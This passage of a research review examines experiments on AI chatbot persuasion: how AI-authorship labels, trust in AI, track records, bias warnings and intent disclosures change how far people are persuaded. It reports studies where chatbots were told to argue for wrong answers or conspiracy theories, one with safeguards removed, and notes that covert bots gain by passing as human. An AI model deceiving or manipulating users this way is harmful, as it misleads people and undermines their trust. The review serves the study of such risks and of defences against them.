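By a rough calculation, if the 87 people had stayed in and their confidence had fallen as much as the AI-label group's, the human label's advantage would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4.0. If their confidence hadn't changed, the advantage would be about 1.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. It would disappear only if they had become about 5 points more confident in the conspiracy theory. But keeping them in would understate the effect of believing the human label, since they didn't believe it. The true effect of that belief could therefore be well below 5.9 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

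The chatbot's style may have widened the gap. A second copy of the model rewrote the replies in a human-like tone for both groups, so that the text wouldn't differ systematically between them. The rewritten replies were less polite and did less to avoid conflict, which people might accept from a journalist but find jarring from an AI. Ballot and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because Boissin and colleagues found no interaction between label and style. But that experiment could easily have missed a modest interaction. The cover story could also have had an effect, because someone who thinks they are helping a trainee practise a difficult conversation might be more willing to concede.

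Participants also rated partners labelled as human 0.68 points more neutral on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of neutrality was associated with final confidence 5.65 points lower. Multiplying the two gives about 3.9 points, or two thirds of the gap between the labels. This mediation analysis doesn't prove that neutrality caused the difference, because the researchers randomised the label but not how neutral people found their partner, and they asked about neutrality only after the conversation. Some participants may have called their partner neutral because it had already persuaded them.

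Still, the ratings count against the machine heuristic, because people found the AI less neutral than the human and more threatening to their freedom and self-image. Within the AI-label group, those who trusted AI more than humans to discuss their beliefs did change their minds more (a correlation of 0.33), but they also answered the trust question afterwards.

### Why two similar experiments disagree

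Boissin and colleagues used nearly the same procedure and found no significant difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake. In the original debunking experiment by Costello and colleagues, only 8% of people chose to discuss a health conspiracy theory, while about 15% chose the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

This explanation has some support. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. But the correction that Xu and colleagues tested was also about health, and attributing it to a chatbot made it little or no less persuasive than leaving the source unspecified. Standard accounts of persuasion predict that people with more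 at stake will pay more attention to the arguments and less to the source, but Ballot and colleagues reply that careful people may use the source as additional evidence. If so, high stakes could make the label matter more or less, and only an experiment that randomises the label across both health and other topics could show which.

They also suggest that the public has become warier of AI after bad experiences with chatbots and news about manipulation. This is possible, but it runs against the long-term trend that Zehnle and colleagues found, so the change would have to be recent or specific to chatbots. The July 2026 experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't show whether this explanation is right, because almost all participants knew they were talking to an AI even without a label.

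Differences in method could explain at least part of the disagreement. Boissin and colleagues kept people who suspected that the "expert" was an AI, which may have hidden a label effect, while Ballot and colleagues removed such people, which would tend to exaggerate one. The participants also differed. Vaccine sceptics may think an AI repeats the official position, and may be less suspicious of a student or journalist. That would fit the neutrality ratings, but Ballot and colleagues had no comparison group of people who trust vaccines.

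The results may also be closer than they look. The smallest penalty in the interval from Ballot and colleagues is 2.58 points, and the largest in the interval from Gallegos and colleagues is 2.89 points compared with a human expert. A penalty between these two values would fit both, if it is reasonable to expect the same effect on conspiracy beliefs as on support for obscure policies.

Ballot and colleagues measured how much more persuasive a chatbot is when it passes as a person. They had no group without a label, so they can't say how much an AI label would matter to people who already know they are using a chatbot. As they point out, the result gives people who run covert bots a reason to keep them secret. But even under the AI label, the conversation lowered confidence by nearly 8 points more than the control chat did.

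## The view that beliefs about the AI's reliability and motives matter most

People interpret an AI label according to their beliefs about AI. Someone who thinks chatbots are accurate and impartial may see the label as a reason to trust the message, while someone who thinks they make things up, or serve whoever pays for them, may see it as a reason to doubt it. Experiments on labels could therefore produce different results because their participants held different beliefs about AI.

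Researchers who hold this view expect AI to persuade people more if they trust it. They also expect that changing people's beliefs about an AI will change how much it persuades them.

### Do people who trust AI change their minds more?

In their 2024 debunking experiments, Costello and colleagues used a single regression to test whether each of 11 characteristics of their 2,190 conspiracy believers changed how well the debunking worked. Only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently mattered, and people with more of either kind of trust changed their minds more. Familiarity with AI and use of it did not consistently matter. Gallegos and colleagues later found similarly that experience with AI had no detectable role in the effect of AI-authorship labels.

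People who distrusted AI were still persuaded. A second analysis used a causal forest, a method that repeatedly splits a sample to find groups that respond differently. For people with minimal trust in AI, it predicted that belief would fall by 6.7 to 13.6 points, with a median of 9.8. The average effects in the two main experiments were 16.8 and 12.3 points. All these figures predate the correction to the data.

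*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Canada but not clearly in Poland. Chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in each country's 2025 election. In Canada, trust in AI was the most important of 19 characteristics in a causal forest, and people with more trust were persuaded more. In Poland, age was the most important, and older people were persuaded less. Both analyses were exploratory, and "importance" reflects how often the method split the sample on a characteristic, not how much persuasion it accounts for.

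Newer evidence gives less support to the view that trust matters. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. Participants' prior trust in AI didn't consistently moderate the results across three experiments. This weakens the 2024 finding, but perhaps not by much. There was no control conversation, and the analysis seems to have tested whether trust affected persuasion more in one direction than the other. If trusting people were easier to persuade in both directions, that test could miss the effect.

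Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, found no clear link either. Each of their 274 American participants met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without a specific cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel. Each extra point of prior trust on a seven-point scale went with 12% higher odds of giving in, but the confidence interval runs from 10% lower to 39% higher. At the top of that range, a 3-point gap in trust would multiply the odds by about 2.7, so the study can't rule out a large relationship. It also can't show whether trust changed how persuasive the chatbot was, because everyone met a persuader and trusting people might have been readier to donate anyway.

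Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found mixed results in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 British adults about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the risks, and an AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated them. For each extra point of trust in the assistant's competence, on a seven-point scale, people's confidence in the experts fell by a further 3.5 points out of 100. But each extra point of emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people felt relying on the assistant, went with a fall that was 2.9 points smaller.

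The two kinds of trust were strongly correlated, at nearly 0.8. Someone who scored a point higher on both would have moved only about half a point further, so this is poor evidence that trust in general makes people easier to persuade. People who rated themselves as more AI-literate had less trust in the assistant's competence, but were more likely to end up rejecting the experts' budget, which the assistant had argued against.

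None of these correlations shows that trust causes persuasion. Yazan and colleagues asked about trust only after people had made their decision, so being persuaded may have made them trust the assistant more. Even when trust is measured beforehand, people who trust AI more may be easier to persuade because of some other trait.

Agreeableness, which might make people both trust an assistant and give way to it, does not explain the link between the two in this study. Yazan and colleagues found that agreeable people trusted the assistant more but were less likely to abandon the experts' recommendation. Other factors that nobody measured could still explain the link, and researchers can only rule them all out by changing people's beliefs about AI at random.

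### Giving the AI a good or bad record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied the AI's track record. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot. On the first four, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, and the students found out the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, the chatbot always disagreed with the student.

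Students adopted the AI's final answer 95% of the time if its four earlier answers had all been right, 80% if half had been right, and 61% if all had been wrong. The last figure is surprisingly high, although the researchers had picked a final question that each student felt unsure about.

This is good evidence that beliefs about reliability affect persuasion, but people need some way to form those beliefs. In later experiments without feedback, a good record gave the chatbot no advantage. A consistently wrong chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time, and a consistently right one 38%. People who argue with a chatbot about immigration or rent control don't see the correct answer afterwards, so they would probably find it just as hard to learn which chatbots to believe.

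Even the students who got feedback couldn't tell why the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had instructed it to argue for wrong answers, but students who had seen it fail every time rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely. A bad record can therefore make people doubt an AI's reliability without revealing its motives.

### Suggesting that the AI is on the other side

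DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a belief that has more to do with the AI's motives in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, argued over three rounds for the view most academic economists hold.

Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read that AI models have biases that their makers try to correct. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the other political side. One of these two got a stronger warning, which also suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ties to the opposing party and showed a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

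Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale after the blank screen and by 0.86 after the stronger warning. The stronger warning therefore cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the weaker warning cut it by 23%. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view after the blank screen, compared with 22% after the stronger warning.

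Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general note about bias. People seem to care more about which side an AI favours than about whether it has flaws. This result fits Ballot and colleagues' finding that people rated supposed humans as more neutral. It is stronger evidence because DiGiuseppe and Robison randomised the reason to doubt the AI's neutrality.

The study found no evidence that prior trust in AI changed how well the warnings worked. This suggests that general trust in AI does little to protect an AI against a specific accusation, though it doesn't show whether trusting people were easier to persuade overall.

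In the transcripts, people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, though they could have ignored a source they thought was biased or dismissed its evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison attribute the extra arguing to party loyalty, which gives people a motive to look for counterarguments.

### Warning people that AI can have a hidden purpose

Party loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because a warning that mentions no party also works. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Some participants read a one-paragraph warning before talking with a chatbot that would usually argue against their view. The warning stated that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and may emphasise one side, and that people can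 prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

In the first experiment, on housing policy, the warning reduced persuasion by 1.81 points on a 0–100 scale. In the second, which covered 15 political topics, it reduced persuasion by 3.23 points, although the interval just includes zero. The second experiment also tested an intent disclosure, which added that the chatbot had instructions to make the participant agree or disagree with a particular statement. This reduced persuasion by 3.50 points, about the same as the general warning, but the sample was too small to rule out either one reducing persuasion by about 3 points more than the other.

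Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). But they also report an average loss of 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40), which looks like a cut of only about a quarter, since people who saw no warning moved by 8.42 points.

The two summaries differ because one is an average of percentages and the other is an average of losses in points. Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentages by splitting the data into 32 comparisons, by topic or persuasion style and by type of warning, and dividing the loss in each comparison by the shift in its own control group.

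Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning halves persuasion in two studies, from 4 points to 2 in a large one and from 12 points to 6 in a small one. The average loss might be 2.4 points if most of the weight goes to the large study, which has the more precise estimate. If the average control shift weights the two studies equally, it is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives a 30% reduction, even though the warning reduced persuasion by 50% in both studies. Something like this could have happened here, because the interval for the control shift runs from 0.50 to 16.34 points, so the shift apparently varied a lot.

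The 48% figure could be too high. The second experiment had only about 27 people per group for each topic, so a control group could move a lot by chance. When that happens, the warning appears to remove a larger share of the persuasion. The percentage also looks more precise, so it gets more weight in the average.

A third problem has the opposite effect and probably makes both percentages too low. The chatbot usually argued against people's initial views, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, so some of the control group's shift probably wasn't persuasion. The loss of about 2 points is the firmest result, and it is probably between a quarter and a half of the chatbot's effect.

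### When trust and persuasion come apart

The warning had little effect on general trust in AI, which fell by 0.83 points on a 0–100 scale (interval −2.35 to 0.69). Orchinik and Rand conclude that the warning protects people against political persuasion without making them distrust AI more broadly.

That may be right, but the evidence that the two effects differ is weaker than it sounds. The interval for trust includes a fall of 2.06 points, the same as the estimated loss of persuasion. The researchers also measured trust only before the warning and after the conversation, so they would have missed any drop that occurred when people read the warning and recovered while they chatted.

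Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study designed mainly to test a longer intervention, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. The tutorial includes examples of manipulation and emotional appeals. People who took it had 42% lower odds of giving in to the chatbot than people who watched a video about the history of AI (P = 0.045). Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a difference in trust can't explain the difference in persuasion.

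By contrast, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) found that lowering people's trust in AI didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article on their reasoning. In its two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, some people read a message that lowered their general trust in AI-generated information before they read the article. A simple disclaimer that such information may be misleading didn't help either.

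Correcting the article's content afterwards reduced its influence, but only the correction and the earlier message together eliminated it. So the message may have helped a little, but too little to detect when it was used alone.

So persuasion and general trust in AI can each fall with little change in the other. This is hard to explain if AI persuades people mainly because they trust AI. It makes more sense if people separate their opinion of AI in general from their beliefs about what a particular chatbot is trying to do.

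Psychologists call the second kind of belief persuasion knowledge, which means awareness that someone is trying to persuade you, and how. A person who asks ChatGPT for recipes every day, and has good reason to trust it, can still realise that a chatbot has been instructed to argue for higher taxes. They might then look for what it leaves out, or think of objections before accepting its claims, even if their answer to a survey question about trusting AI stays the same.

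The same idea could explain why lowering trust didn't protect readers of the misleading article. If people hear that AI text is often wrong, they know to expect mistakes, but they may not notice any in a plausible article. They also haven't learned that anyone is trying to steer them, or in which direction.

The most direct evidence for this mechanism comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's test of an intent disclosure. The disclosure halved the chatbot's effect and raised persuasion knowledge by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. People who saw it also reported thinking of more counterarguments, by 0.49 points. But the researchers measured persuasion knowledge and counterarguing after the conversation, so people may have reported more of each because they had already resisted the chatbot.

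The contrast has other possible explanations. Spearing and colleagues used an article, while Orchinik and Rand used conversations, in which people can question a claim as soon as they doubt it. Political attitudes may also respond to warnings differently from factual reasoning. Orchinik and Rand caution that their warning might work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

Suspicion about an AI's motives may also have little effect unless it bears on the topic. That could be why Liu and colleagues found a supposedly Chinese chatbot about as persuasive as a supposedly American one. The accusation of party bias, by contrast, gave people a reason to doubt the kind of argument they were about to hear.

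### Conversations that make people trust AI more

Persuasion can also change trust. In their 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues asked people how much they trusted AI before and after the conversation. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. When it argued against the conspiracy theory, belief in it fell by 12.1 points and trust in AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.7 points and trust rose by 0.51.

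People trusted the chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories more than the one that argued against them, even though it was less accurate. The difference in trust is small but statistically significant, and it appeared again in the second experiment, with the standard version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, an automated fact-checker gave the claims of the chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories an average of 70 out of 100, compared with 79 for the other chatbot. People also thought the chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories made stronger arguments, was more collaborative and gave them more new information. They thought the two chatbots were about equally unbiased.

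Costello and colleagues suggest that people liked the chatbot that argued for a theory better because it agreed with them. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the chatbot that argued against a theory had to challenge their judgement. No group chatted about something neutral, so part of the rise in trust may have come from having a pleasant conversation with an AI. But that can't explain the gap between the two groups, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

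This is another reason to doubt correlations based on trust measured after a conversation. It also means that how much people trust a chatbot can be a poor guide to whether it deserves their trust. The participants answered the trust question before they learned that the chatbot had misled them, so their answers don't show whether the extra trust lasted once they knew.
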